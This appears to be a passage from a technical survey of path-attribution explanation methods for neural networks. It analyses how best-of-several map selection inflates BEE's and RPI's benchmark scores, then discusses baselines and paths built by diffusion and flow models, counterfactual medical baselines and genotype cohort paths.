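Whether this variation is an error depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues have in mind researchers who train a classifier to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will grow. A pattern that changes with the random seed is noise to these researchers. But if someone is checking a classifier already in use, the same pattern may accurately describe how that classifier works, and averaging over fifty other networks would hide it.

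## Mixtures of baseline types and choosing the best map

Weighted IG gives more weight to baselines whose maps do well on a deletion test. Best-of-T selection gives all the weight to the best-scoring map. This selection is the most distinctive feature of the random-baseline methods developed by Oren Barkan, Yehonatan Elisha and their colleagues. These methods score high partly because of the selection itself, and the published experiments allow a rough estimate of how much it contributes.

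### From one random baseline to a learned mixture

*Stochastic Integrated Explanations for Vision Models* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) introduced SIX, the first of these methods, for image models. SIX draws random baselines for the internal representations of several layers, computes a map from each baseline, and keeps the map that scores best on a chosen metric. *Probabilistic Path Integration with Mixture of Baseline Distributions* (2024), by the same group, builds the baseline distribution from several simpler ones and learns their weights separately for each combination of model architecture and metric.

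Randomized Path-Integration (RPI) is the version for language models, described in *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024). It draws 24 baselines for the attention matrices in the model's last layer and keeps the best of the 24 resulting maps. The baselines come from a fixed distribution, with no mixture weights to learn.

Baseline Exploration-Exploitation (BEE; Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned mixture of baseline types for images. The mixture's weights depend on both the image being explained and the metric. By default, BEE works on the network's last convolutional or attention layer, draws eight baselines and keeps the best map.

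### BEE's five types of baseline

Each baseline has the same shape as the layer's activations. In a convolutional network, the activations form a stack of channels, and each channel is a small grid of positions across the image.

| Type | How BEE draws it |
|---|---|
| Constant | A random value for each channel, within that channel's range |
| Blur | The activations themselves, blurred by a random amount |
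| Uniform | Independent uniform noise within each channel's range |
| Normal | The activations plus Gaussian noise of random strength |
| Train Data | The activations for 100 random training images, with the 100 resulting maps averaged |

Train Data is the only baseline type that involves averaging. It resembles Expected Gradients applied inside a layer, and each draw takes a hundred times as much computation as a draw of any other type.

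According to the appendix, the noise variance for the Normal type is a random number between 0.1 and 0.5, divided by the range of the channel's activations. A channel with a range of 4 therefore gets a quarter of the variance of a channel with a range of 1, which is odd because one would expect it to need more.

Barkan and colleagues justify the mixture by noting that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found no best baseline type. They reason that a richer distribution is more likely to produce at least one good baseline. This argument makes sense for selecting the best map, where one good draw is enough, but it would not support averaging the maps, because the bad draws also affect the average.

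### The map formula

Let $h = H(x)$ be the layer's activations for the explained input, $G$ the rest of the network, and $b$ a baseline for the layer. With $n = 10$ steps and $v_k = b + \tfrac{k}{n}(h - b)$, BEE's map for a convolutional network is

$$m = u\left(\frac{h-b}{n}\circ\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla G(v_k)\circ v_k\right),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $u$ averages over the channels and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a vision transformer, the attention matrices take the place of the activations. BEE passes its random baselines through a softmax so that each row remains a probability distribution.

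Apart from the layer, the method differs from IG only in the extra factor $v_k$, which multiplies each gradient by the activation at that point of the path. This factor breaks completeness. For example, if the two pixels in $F = x_1^2x_2$ stand for the activations, a zero baseline gives attributions of $(1/2, 1/4)$, which sum to 3/4, while the output rises by 1.

The effect is easy to work out for a ResNet, because only an average over positions and a linear layer come between its last convolutional block and the class score. The slope $w$ for an activation $a$ is then constant. IG would give it $w(a-b)$, while BEE's formula gives

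$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w\,(a^2 - b^2).$$

A Constant baseline subtracts the same amount at every position in a channel, so every Constant draw ranks the positions in the same order and gets the same insertion and deletion scores. A Normal baseline is $b = a + \varepsilon$, and it contributes $-w(a\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2/2)$. If the noise has variance $s^2$, this contribution averages to $-ws^2/2$, which is the same at every position. The average over many Normal baselines would therefore be a flat map, and the ranking in any single Normal map comes from the noise.

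Barkan and colleagues do not make this calculation. Its result follows from their formula, apart from a small error due to the ten-step sum, if the class score is taken before the softmax.

### Learning which type to draw

BEE uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose which baseline type to draw. Each type is drawn with a probability that roughly matches its chance of being the best, given the evidence so far. Always using the type that had done best so far might never find a better one, and drawing all five equally often would waste attempts on poor types.

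An auxiliary network, which starts as a copy of the classifier, turns the image into a vector $c(x)$. Each type $z$ has a random vector $w^z$ whose entries are normal with means $g_i^z$ and precisions $q_i^z$ (a precision is 1 divided by a variance). BEE models the probability that type $z$ produces a good map for $x$ as $\sigma(c(x)\cdot w^z)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. All means start at 0 and all precisions at 1. Each round has five steps:

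1. Draw a vector $w^z$ for every type and choose the type with the largest $c(x)\cdot w^z$.
2. Draw a baseline of that type and compute its map.
3. Score the map on the chosen metric and convert the score into a reward $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. If the score is a continuous number, the chance of $+1$ equals its rank among earlier scores, so a map that beats 80% of them gets $+1$ with probability 0.8.
4. Replace the mean vector $g$ of the chosen type with the vector $u$ that minimises
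$$-\log\sigma\big(y\,u\cdot c(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i(u_i - g_i)^2,$$
and adjust the auxiliary network to reduce the same quantity.
5. Increase each precision $q_i$ of that type by $\sigma(g\cdot c(x))\,\sigma(-g\cdot c(x))\,c(x)_i^2$.

The first term in step 4 moves the mean towards predicting the reward, and the second keeps it close to its old value. As the precision grows, the mean moves less.

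For example, let $c(x)$ be the single number 1 and suppose a type earns $+1$ on its first try. Its mean rises from 0 to 0.40, so its estimated chance of success rises from 50% to 60%. Its precision rises from 1 to 1.24. BEE then has a 62% chance of choosing this type next over a single untried rival. BEE keeps exploring because the rival still gets 38% of the draws. The mixture weights are these probabilities of winning step 1, which BEE never stores as separate numbers.

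Barkan and colleagues run this procedure on 5000 ImageNet training images, separately for each metric. The pretrained version of BEE then keeps the distribution fixed and can draw all eight baselines for a new image at once. The fine-tuned version keeps updating the means and precisions on the new image, so it must draw the baselines one after another. In one example, fine-tuning on the same metric converged on Normal baselines for one animal photograph and Blur baselines for another.

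### Results on ResNet-101

The main experiment uses the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows scores for the ResNet-101 classifier, multiplied by 100. SIC is the softmax information curve, and higher scores are better. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), an earlier method from the same group, repeats the integration over several layers.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | SIC |
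|---|---|---|---|
| IG on pixels | 39.87 | 13.49 | 54.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.14 | 13.97 | 76.91 |
| IIA | 48.01 | 13.18 | 78.52 |
| IG on last-layer activations | 47.53 | 13.72 | 76.85 |
| IG on pixels, with BEE's sampling and selection | 42.13 | 13.01 | 70.62 |
| BEE, pretrained, weights ignore the image | 50.19 | 11.56 | 80.94 |
| BEE, pretrained | 51.15 | 11.19 | 81.23 |
| BEE, fine-tuned | 51.73 | 10.42 | 81.51 |

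Barkan and colleagues found that both full versions of BEE beat every comparison method on all eight metrics they used, and they report the same pattern on four other architectures. Fine-tuning adds little to pretraining.

Much of pretrained BEE's lead over IG on insertion comes from the choice of layer. Moving plain IG from the pixels to the last layer raises its score by 7.66 points, and switching to pretrained BEE adds another 3.62. IG on the last layer scores very close to Grad-CAM on all three metrics because both methods multiply each activation by its weight. IG's attributions in this layer equal these products when the baseline is zero, while Grad-CAM adds the products up and discards negative totals.

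On the deletion metric, IG does slightly worse on activations than on pixels, so using a layer's activations explains none of BEE's improvement there. The possible sources are the random baselines, the extra factor in the formula and the selection of the best map.

### What keeping the best map does to a score

Suppose the insertion scores of a method's maps for an image are normally distributed with mean 48 and standard deviation 2. If the method makes one map, it will score 48 on average. If it uses the same process to make eight independent maps and keeps the best, it will average about 50.8, because the largest of eight normal draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Testing on 50,000 images doesn't shrink this gap, because the method keeps the best of eight maps for every image.

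As the number of draws grows, an average over baselines converges to a fixed map, while a selected map moves further into the tail of the distribution. Its expected lead over the mean is 1.03 standard deviations for four draws, 1.42 for eight and 2.34 for 64.

The classifier is deterministic, so the winning map will get the same insertion score if someone tests it again, and the gain is not a measurement error. That is enough for a user who only wants a high insertion score. The score becomes a problem when it is used as evidence for other claims, such as that random baselines make better maps than fixed ones, or that the winning map is more faithful than a map produced in a single attempt.

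Selection also rewards types of baseline whose maps vary a lot. For each metric, Barkan and colleagues counted how often each type produced the best map for an image:

| Type | Insertion | Deletion | Positive perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Uniform | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Blur | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Constant | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Train Data | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

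They interpret these win-rates as evidence that certain notions of missing information score better on the metrics. The win-rates could also reflect how much scores vary within each baseline type. Normal and Uniform baselines add fresh noise to every activation, and together they win 67% of the time on insertion and 70% on deletion. Constant baselines should all produce nearly the same ranking on this network, so trying eight of them improves the best score little over trying one. Each Train Data map is an average of 100 maps, which cuts its random variation to about a tenth. If the scores vary proportionately less, the best of eight such maps should beat the average score by only about 0.14 of the standard deviation without averaging. Train Data could therefore have the best average score of all five types and still rarely win.

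The Normal type's success on insertion is especially hard to explain in terms of missing information, because the printed formula implies a flat average map. Either the code does something the formula omits, or choosing the best map picks out useful rankings from random ones.

### The effect of selection in RPI

The experiments on language models provide a more direct measurement, because they include the result for a single draw. RPI draws a baseline for the attention matrix $A$ by adding noise in the manner of a diffusion model. It picks a time step $t$ at random and draws

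$$b \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,A,\ (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,I\big),$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. An early step gives a slightly noisy copy of the attention matrix, and a late one gives almost pure noise. RPI then integrates the product of attention and its gradient over 30 steps and averages over the attention heads. One row of the resulting matrix provides the attributions for the words, or more exactly for the tokens into which the model divides the text. For BERT it is the row of the special first token, and for Llama 2 and Mistral it is the row of the last token.

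One of the metrics is comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions. Higher is better. Barkan and colleagues measured it for a BERT model on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, using different numbers of draws. The last column below, which is not from their paper, shows what selection alone would produce if single-draw scores were normally distributed with a mean of 0.239, the measured value, and a standard deviation of 0.2, chosen to fit.

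| Draws | Measured comprehensiveness | Expected best of normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.342 | 0.352 |
| 4 | 0.447 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 0.534 | 0.524 |
| 16 | 0.600 | 0.592 |
| 24 | 0.622 | 0.629 |
| 32 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The columns match closely. Plain IG, which uses one fixed baseline, scores 0.278, so RPI with a single draw is worse than IG, as it is on the other four metrics. RPI overtakes IG on comprehensiveness with the better of two maps, and with the best of 24 its score is more than twice IG's.

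Most of the difference disappears when IG is given 24 random baselines and the same selection. IG on the input embeddings then reaches 0.614, compared with RPI's 0.622, and does slightly better than RPI on two of the five metrics. Barkan and colleagues present this as evidence that their resampling can improve other methods. The result also shows that moving to the attention layer and multiplying by the attention scores contribute little here.

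Adding layers has a similar effect. When RPI chooses among maps from all 12 layers, comprehensiveness rises to 0.725, although the first layer alone reaches only 0.411 and the last only 0.610. A larger pool can never make the best score worse, however poor the additions are. (The headline figure of 0.622 matches the appendix's result for the third-to-last layer, even though the paper describes the main results as coming from the last.)

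Even with 24 attempts, RPI does not always score best in Barkan and colleagues' own results, although they describe its performance as superior in every setting. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, DecompX beats RPI on comprehensiveness for BERT (0.445 against 0.231, with plain IG at 0.264). DecompX tracks how each token's contribution passes through the network's layers and produces one map. On film-review sentences with Llama 2, asking a chat version of the model to rank the tokens beat RPI on sufficiency, the drop in probability when only the top 20% of tokens remain (0.119 against 0.137, lower being better).

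### How much of BEE's lead is selection?

The BEE paper has no result for a single draw. Its appendix varies $T$ from 4 to 64, with these results for the pretrained version on ResNet-101:

| Maps to choose from | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 50.66 | 51.15 | 51.79 | 52.63 | 53.12 |
| Deletion | 12.12 | 11.19 | 10.36 | 9.81 | 8.47 |

Barkan and colleagues cite these figures to show that eight draws are enough to beat the comparison methods. But the scores are still improving at 64 draws, as one would expect from selection.

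If the scores for each image are roughly normal, BEE's average score should rise linearly with the expected maximum of $T$ standard normal draws. Extending a fitted line back to $T = 1$ gives an insertion score of about 48.5 and a deletion score of about 14.9. The insertion score is close to Grad-CAM's 48.14 and IIA's 48.01, but the deletion score is worse than every other method's in the ResNet-101 table, including that of IG on pixels.

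This is an extrapolation, and a mixture of five types may not produce normally distributed scores. One can check the approach on RPI, where the single-draw result is known. A line through RPI's results for 4, 8, 16 and 32 draws predicts a comprehensiveness of 0.265 for one draw, slightly above the measured 0.239. If the extrapolation is about as accurate for BEE, selection accounts for most of BEE's lead over IIA on insertion and all of it on deletion.

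The experiments on pixels gave similar results. Barkan and colleagues applied BEE's sampling and selection to three path methods: IG, Guided IG, and Blur IG, whose path gradually removes blur from the image. This raised their insertion scores from 39.87, 37.92 and 36.04 to 42.13, 42.45 and 41.93, respectively. Guided IG moved from second place to first, and the gap between best and worst shrank from 3.83 points to 0.52. The difference between two path methods can therefore be smaller than the effect of selecting the best of eight attempts for one of them.

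However, selection on pixels left IG far below BEE's insertion score, so the choice of layer matters a lot for that metric. On the softmax information curve, selection raised IG's score from 54.67 to 70.62, while IG on activations scored 76.85 without selection.

Choosing the best map also takes computation that Barkan and colleagues leave out of their discussion of running time. They point out that pretrained BEE is about as fast as IG if the GPU is large enough to process all 80 interpolated representations (ten steps for each of eight baselines) in one batch. But BEE must also score the eight maps before choosing one. An insertion test that restores pixels in steps of 10% takes about ten runs of the classifier per map, or about 80 for all eight.

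### The case for selecting

Barkan and colleagues argue that because researchers don't agree on the right baseline or the right metric, it is useful to have a method that adapts to whichever metric the user prefers. They are open about the final step, which they write as a maximum over candidate maps. Users can also make this selection in practice, because they can run the insertion test on any image with the model's own prediction as the class of interest.

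If the goal is to score well on the metric, though, a user could optimise the map for it directly instead of choosing the best of eight random maps. IG, Grad-CAM and IIA are then weak comparisons because none of them is designed to optimise the metric. A fairer comparison would also choose the best of eight maps for each of these methods, for example by adding random noise to the Grad-CAM map to produce eight versions.

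They also compared BEE with a version that draws the five types equally often. On 3000 images and with up to 100 draws, the equal mixture did clearly worse. Since both versions select from the same number of maps, this is good evidence that the learned weights help. BEE's curve approaches that of the best single type, which suggests that the weights help mainly by avoiding draws from weaker types. Someone who knew the best type for a metric in advance could use it alone.

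The benefit of adapting the weights to each image is smaller. The version of BEE whose weights don't depend on the image counts each baseline type's successes and failures for the metric. It scored 50.19 on insertion, about one point less than the full pretrained version, and did slightly better than that version on two of the eight metrics.

Barkan and colleagues do not report a score for the average of the same eight maps, which would allow the most direct comparison between selection and averaging. There is little basis in theory for predicting the result. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) note that work on combining explanations has been largely empirical, with limited understanding of why it works and when it fails.

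### Does the winner on one metric do well on another?

The BEE and RPI papers don't show whether a map chosen for its insertion score also does well on other tests, which is the important question for someone who wants to know what the model responds to. Both papers use a separately chosen map for each metric. The eight scores for BEE on ResNet-101 therefore describe up to eight different maps per image, and no single map need achieve them all, whereas Grad-CAM's scores all describe the same map.

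The gain on a second metric depends on how the two metrics correlate across draws. If a map's scores on the two metrics are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the map that scores best of eight on the first metric lies on average $1.42\rho$ standard deviations above the mean on the second, or 0.43 standard deviations when $\rho = 0.3$. Its average score on the second metric equals the mean if $\rho$ is zero and falls below it if $\rho$ is negative.

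Neither paper reports these correlations, but there are signs that they are not close to 1. Barkan and colleagues show two review sentences for which the map with the best sufficiency and the map with the best comprehensiveness highlight different words. BEE's win-rates also differ between deletion and positive perturbation, which are nearly the same test, since both black out the highest-ranked pixels first in steps of 10%. Train Data baselines win 13% of the time on positive perturbation but 2% on deletion, and Normal baselines overtake Blur. If the two tests usually chose the same map, the win-rates would be much closer.

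Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that BEE optimises for one metric at a time, while practitioners often want one explanation that does well on several. They suggest a reward that combines metrics but warn that the metrics may conflict. A combined reward would still inflate the selected map's score on every metric it includes, so an independent check would need a metric that was not used to select the map.

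## Paths built by diffusion models

Selecting the best of several maps doesn't address an older criticism, that the images along a path don't resemble the classifier's training data. Kim and colleagues responded by planning the path in an autoencoder's compressed representation of images. Other methods use a diffusion model, or a related model called a flow model, to build the path or supply its baseline. These models start from random noise, but some of the resulting attribution methods use no randomness when they explain an image. In the one experiment that separates the effect of the path from that of the baseline, most of the benefit comes from the baseline.

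### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* and *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* both summarise the procedure, although by "attribution" they mean tracing a generated picture back to training images. Training takes a clean image $z_0$ and mixes in Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

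RPI draws its baselines for attention matrices in the same way. As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the image fades and the noise grows. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the image keeps 71% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. A network $\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$ learns to predict the noise from the noisy image, as *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes.

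To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) gives each step as a draw from a Gaussian with mean

$$\mu_\theta(z_t, t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(z_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\Big),$$

where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that training adds at step $t$, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$'s up to $t$. The steps are small because many clean images could lie behind one very noisy image. The network can only predict the average of the noise patterns that fit, and subtracting all of it at once would leave a blur.

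This sampler adds fresh noise at each step. Another sampler, DDIM, can leave this noise out, and then a given starting noise image always follows the same route to the same picture.

### Denoising Diffusion Path

Lei and colleagues introduced Denoising Diffusion Path in 2024. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes it as using an auxiliary diffusion model to build a path in pieces, keeping the intermediate images close to the training distribution. This is meant to reduce noise in the attribution map.

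The small function $F = x_1^2x_2$ shows what such a path changes. Suppose that in natural two-pixel images the second pixel is always the square of the first. The straight line from black to white then passes through unnatural images such as $(1/2, 1/2)$, while the curve $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ passes only through natural ones. Along the curve,

$$a_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha\cdot\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad a_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\cdot 2\alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12,$$

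instead of IG's $(2/3, 1/3)$. If the pieces of a path are straight, its attribution is the sum of the IG attributions from each image to the next. A single stop at the natural image $(1/2, 1/4)$ already gives $(0.54, 0.46)$, most of the way to the curve's answer.

A path built by a diffusion model preserves completeness as long as it starts at $b$ and ends at $x$. It also preserves linearity if the diffusion model builds it without using the classifier. Steering the denoising with the classifier's gradients would break linearity because the path would then depend on the classifier, as it does in Guided IG.

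Gradients at natural-looking images may not be cleaner. The explained input $x$ is itself a natural image, and its plain gradient is noisy enough that people invented SmoothGrad to clean it up. Keeping the path near the data may remove the noise that strange inputs cause, but it can't remove the noise in the gradient at $x$.

Manifold Integrated Gradients, which Zaher and colleagues introduced in the same year, has a similar aim but uses a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses images into short codes and decodes them again. If $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, a small change $du$ in the code moves the decoded image by a squared distance of about $du^\top J^\top J\,du$. The method follows the shortest path by this measure, which gives distance along the surface of images the decoder can produce.

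### Following a flow from noise to the image

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, use Rectified Flow, a relative of diffusion models that learns a velocity instead of a noise prediction. Training pairs a noise image $z_0$ with a real image $z_1$, picks a point on the line between them and teaches a network $v_\theta$ to predict the direction of travel by minimising

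$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta\big((1-t)z_0 + t z_1,\ t\big) - (z_1 - z_0)\big\|^2 .$$

Following the learned velocity from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ turns noise into a picture. To explain the prediction for $x$:

1. Start at $x$ and follow the velocity backwards to $t = 0$. The noise image reached there is the baseline $b$.
2. Follow the velocity forwards from $b$, storing the images $z_0, \dots, z_K$.
3. Replace the last stored image with $x$, because numerical error can make the return trip miss it.
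4. Add up gradients times movements:
$$a_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(z_k)\,\big(z_{k+1,i} - z_{k,i}\big).$$

Once the flow has been trained, the method is deterministic. The same photograph always leads back to the same noise image, and the method uses that one path without averaging. The sum of the attributions approaches $F(x) - F(b)$ as the number of steps increases. On small pictures of birds, the relative error was 19.3% with 10 steps, 5.3% with 50 and 1.3% with 200.

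Zhang and colleagues bound this error by $\tfrac{M}{2}\sum_k\|z_{k+1}-z_k\|^2$, where $M$ limits the curvature of $F$. On a smooth path, doubling the number of steps halves the bound. The bound also suggests that the error may not shrink on a path that receives fresh noise at every denoising step. For $F(x) = x^2$ with one pixel, a step of size $\delta$ from $z$ changes the output by $2z\delta + \delta^2$, but the sum in step 4 includes only $2z\delta$. If each of $n$ steps includes independent noise of variance $1/n$, the missing $\delta^2$ terms add up to about 1 however large $n$ is. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step fixes this for $F = x^2$, so integration along a noisy sampler should at least avoid the simplest rule, which uses only the gradient at the start of each step.

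### Once the path is fixed

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their axioms, the choice of path fully determines how the output is divided among the features. The axioms are completeness, linearity, a dummy property, independence from the speed of travel along the path, and a requirement that feature $i$'s share depend only on, and vary continuously with, the product of its slope and its own movement along the path.

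The proof assumes that there is a function for which feature $i$ has the same record along the path and every other feature's record is zero. For that function, the other features get no share under the dummy property, so by completeness feature $i$ gets the whole change in output, which is the integral of its record. Since a feature's share may depend only on its record, feature $i$ must get the same amount for the original function.

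The result depends mostly on the last axiom, which arguably nearly assumes the answer. Still, the axiom excludes some rules in use, such as SIGMA, which rescales all gradients by a common factor and so makes one pixel's share depend on how the other pixels moved. The helper function may also not exist when a path crosses itself, because a smooth function has only one gradient at the crossing point.

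### The ideal path is a straight line

Many flows turn the same distribution of noise into the same distribution of images. Zhang and colleagues want the one that moves everything as little as possible, measured by the average squared speed. This is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Under suitable conditions, the best flow moves each noise image in a straight line to a real image, with the pairs chosen to minimize the average squared distance within each pair.

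The ideal version of the method is therefore plain IG, and its only novelty is using the noise image that optimal transport pairs with $x$ as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. So even a perfect transport flow would not support the idea that attribution paths should be curved.

Learned flows do curve somewhat. Suppose a single pixel has the same standard normal distribution in the noise and in the data. The flow could leave every value unchanged, but training pairs noise with data at random, and the midpoint between two independent values has a standard deviation of 0.71. A pixel that starts at 1 therefore falls to 0.71 halfway along the path and then returns to 1. A second round of training, called Reflow, uses the pairs that the first flow produced. In this example, those pairs match each value with itself, so the pixel no longer moves.

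In a ten-dimensional test with Gaussian distributions, where the optimal flow is known exactly, the first-round flow had an average squared speed 22% higher than the optimal flow. Reflow reduced the excess to 0.2%, and a third round brought no further improvement. Reflow is not guaranteed to get this close to the optimum on images, because it may not find the optimal pairing.

A curved path can give nonzero attribution to a feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input, an advantage that is lost when the path is straightened. For $F = x_1x_2$, let $x_2$ move steadily from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ makes that detour from 1 down to 0.71 and back. The attributions are $(0.19, 0.81)$, compared with $(0,1)$ on the straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. However, the amount attributed to $x_1$ depends on the detour, which reflects the training procedure and not the classifier.

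### Baseline or route?

The main image tests compare the first-round flow with a DDIM path and other methods. They use ResNet-18 classifiers for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and for the gender label on CelebA-HQ, a set of face portraits, and include only images that the classifier labels correctly with a confidence above 0.8. Path length below is relative to the straight-line distance between the path's endpoints. The deletion score is measured by replacing pixels with zeros, and lower is better.

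| Method | Path length, CIFAR-10 | Deletion, CIFAR-10 | Path length, CelebA-HQ | Deletion, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.000 | 0.670 | 1.000 | 0.188 |
| GradientSHAP | – | 0.691 | – | 0.188 |
| SmoothGrad | – | 0.525 | – | 0.216 |
| DDIM path | 1.059 | 0.444 | 1.047 | 0.175 |
| Rectified Flow path | 1.023 | 0.456 | 1.011 | 0.184 |

Both generative paths do much better than IG on CIFAR-10, but on the face images in CelebA-HQ the gains are only 7% for DDIM and 2% for Rectified Flow. The scores also vary widely from image to image, with standard deviations of almost 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.3 on CelebA-HQ. Zhang and colleagues describe their method's deletion results as competitive and don't claim that it is better overall.

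These paths stay close to the straight line between their endpoints. A path 2.3% longer than the line can deviate from it by at most 11% of the distance between the endpoints, and a path 5.9% longer by at most 17%. Any large difference from IG with a fixed baseline is therefore more likely to come from the starting point than from the path's shape.

A further experiment on a subset of CIFAR-10 tests this directly by running ordinary straight-line IG from the baseline that the flow found:

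| Method | Deletion, black | Deletion, blur | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, original baseline | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| IG, baseline from the flow | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |
| Flow path, same baseline | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |

The straight line scores better than the learned route on both deletion tests. The learned route scores slightly better on insertion, but 86% of its gain over the original IG remains when the route is straightened. I would not generalize these results to all diffusion paths, because the flow's route is already nearly straight and Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test on DDIM.

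The experiment lacks a control that uses a noise image unrelated to $x$ as the baseline. The flow's baseline looks like random noise, and Goh and colleagues had already improved IG's score curve by replacing a black baseline with a single noise image. Without this control, we can't tell whether the gain comes from carefully pairing $x$ with its baseline or just from using noise.

### Diffusion models as a source of baselines

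If most of the benefit comes from the baseline, a simpler approach is to use the diffusion model to generate a good baseline and keep the straight-line path. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) does this for medical data. Its baseline is a counterfactual, a healthy version of the patient's own scan, so "missing" refers to the absence of disease rather than of pixels.

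In the earlier example of the patient whose blood sugar reads zero, a healthy counterfactual would have a normal reading, so the fatal reading could receive attribution.

The basic version uses a single counterfactual, so it does not average. A variant generates 50 of them for each scan by letting DDIM add some fresh noise at every denoising step, and averages the IG maps:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{b\sim p_{\mathrm{CF}}(x)}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b)\big],$$

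where $p_{\mathrm{CF}}(x)$ is the distribution of counterfactuals for $x$.

This is Expected Gradients with a much narrower baseline distribution. Random training scans differ from $x$ in anatomy, position and brightness, and all these differences can receive attribution. Healthy versions of the same scan should differ from it mainly where the disease is. However, the baseline distribution now depends on $x$, and the guarantee that averaged IG changes smoothly with the input assumes a fixed baseline distribution. A small change in the scan could therefore change the attribution map abruptly if it changes what the diffusion model generates.

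The narrowness also means that any feature the generator leaves unchanged gets zero attribution, because it is the same in the input and the baseline. Suppose a classifier recognises a hospital's label in the corner of its scans because that hospital treats sicker patients. A diffusion model used to generate a healthy version of a scan may reasonably leave the label unchanged. The label then gets zero attribution, even if the classifier relies on nothing else. All 50 counterfactuals may share this fault, so averaging won't reveal it. Baselines drawn from ordinary training scans would reveal it, because some of those scans lack the label.

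### Natural to which model?

The argument for generative paths assumes that the classifier is reliable on images that are likely under the diffusion model, but the two models may have been trained on different data. In the earlier example, the second pixel is the square of the first. If only the generator's training images have this property, and the classifier was trained on plain grey images, the generated path follows the curve. Every image between the two ends is then absent from the classifier's training data, and the attribution is $(1/2, 1/2)$. For the same classifier, a generator trained on the classifier's own images would produce the straight line and give $(2/3, 1/3)$.

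The two models can differ in which images are natural to them, even when they share a dataset, because diffusion models also train on noisy images and ordinary classifiers don't. The midpoint of a straight line from noise to a photograph is the photograph at half contrast with noise on top. A flow model trains on such images, but the activations that Luo and colleagues plotted suggest that a path from noise may be less natural to the classifier than IG's path from black. SmoothGrad has the same weakness but averages over many noise patterns, while a single path from noise carries one pattern that gradually fades.

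Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their path stays on the surface of natural images. They point out that the intermediate images generally follow neither the noise distribution nor the data distribution. They also warn that a generator with poor coverage or spurious correlations can produce misleading maps that reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier's behaviour.

They measured one part of this dependence by training the flow from three different random seeds. With first-round flows, the resulting maps had an average rank correlation of only 0.66. This variation comes entirely from the flow, whereas the variation that Woerl and colleagues measured could reflect real differences between the classifiers being explained. Reflow raised the correlation to 0.88, but the main image tests used first-round flows, so their deletion scores come from the less stable version of the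 method.

A theorem in the same paper bounds the error in each attribution by $C\epsilon$ when the learned velocity differs from the ideal one by at most $\epsilon$. The bound can be weak because $C$ contains the factor $e^{L}$, where $L$ measures how quickly the velocity can change from one image to a nearby one. This factor is 148 at $L = 5$. The theorem also assumes that the classifier's gradient changes smoothly, which rules out ReLU networks such as the ones tested. Zhang and colleagues found that larger errors in the velocity went with larger errors in the maps, with a median correlation above 0.95. On images, they measured both errors against a fully trained flow because the ideal one is unknown.

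The second model also adds computing time, because the method must solve for the path backwards and forwards through the flow network as well as compute one classifier gradient per step. The paper gives no running times.

### Paths without a second model

Some methods build paths from familiar examples without using a generator. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* describes Enhanced Integrated Gradients, a method by Jha and colleagues that links neighbouring data points and takes the shortest route through them from the baseline to the input. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) builds its paths from the genotypes of real people in the study.

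Genotypes are a good case for building the path from real examples. Each position in the genome can take only a few values, so there is no smooth surface for a generative model to learn. Rounding every position to a valid value doesn't help much, because the whole combination may still be one that nobody has. Moving the baseline closer to the data also leaves a straight line through unobserved combinations. A path made of real examples has no unfamiliar points, but neighbouring examples usually differ in several features at once. Dividing the change in output between those features requires either using gradients at the points on the path or running the model on mixtures of the two examples, and the mixtures bring back some of the unfamiliar inputs.

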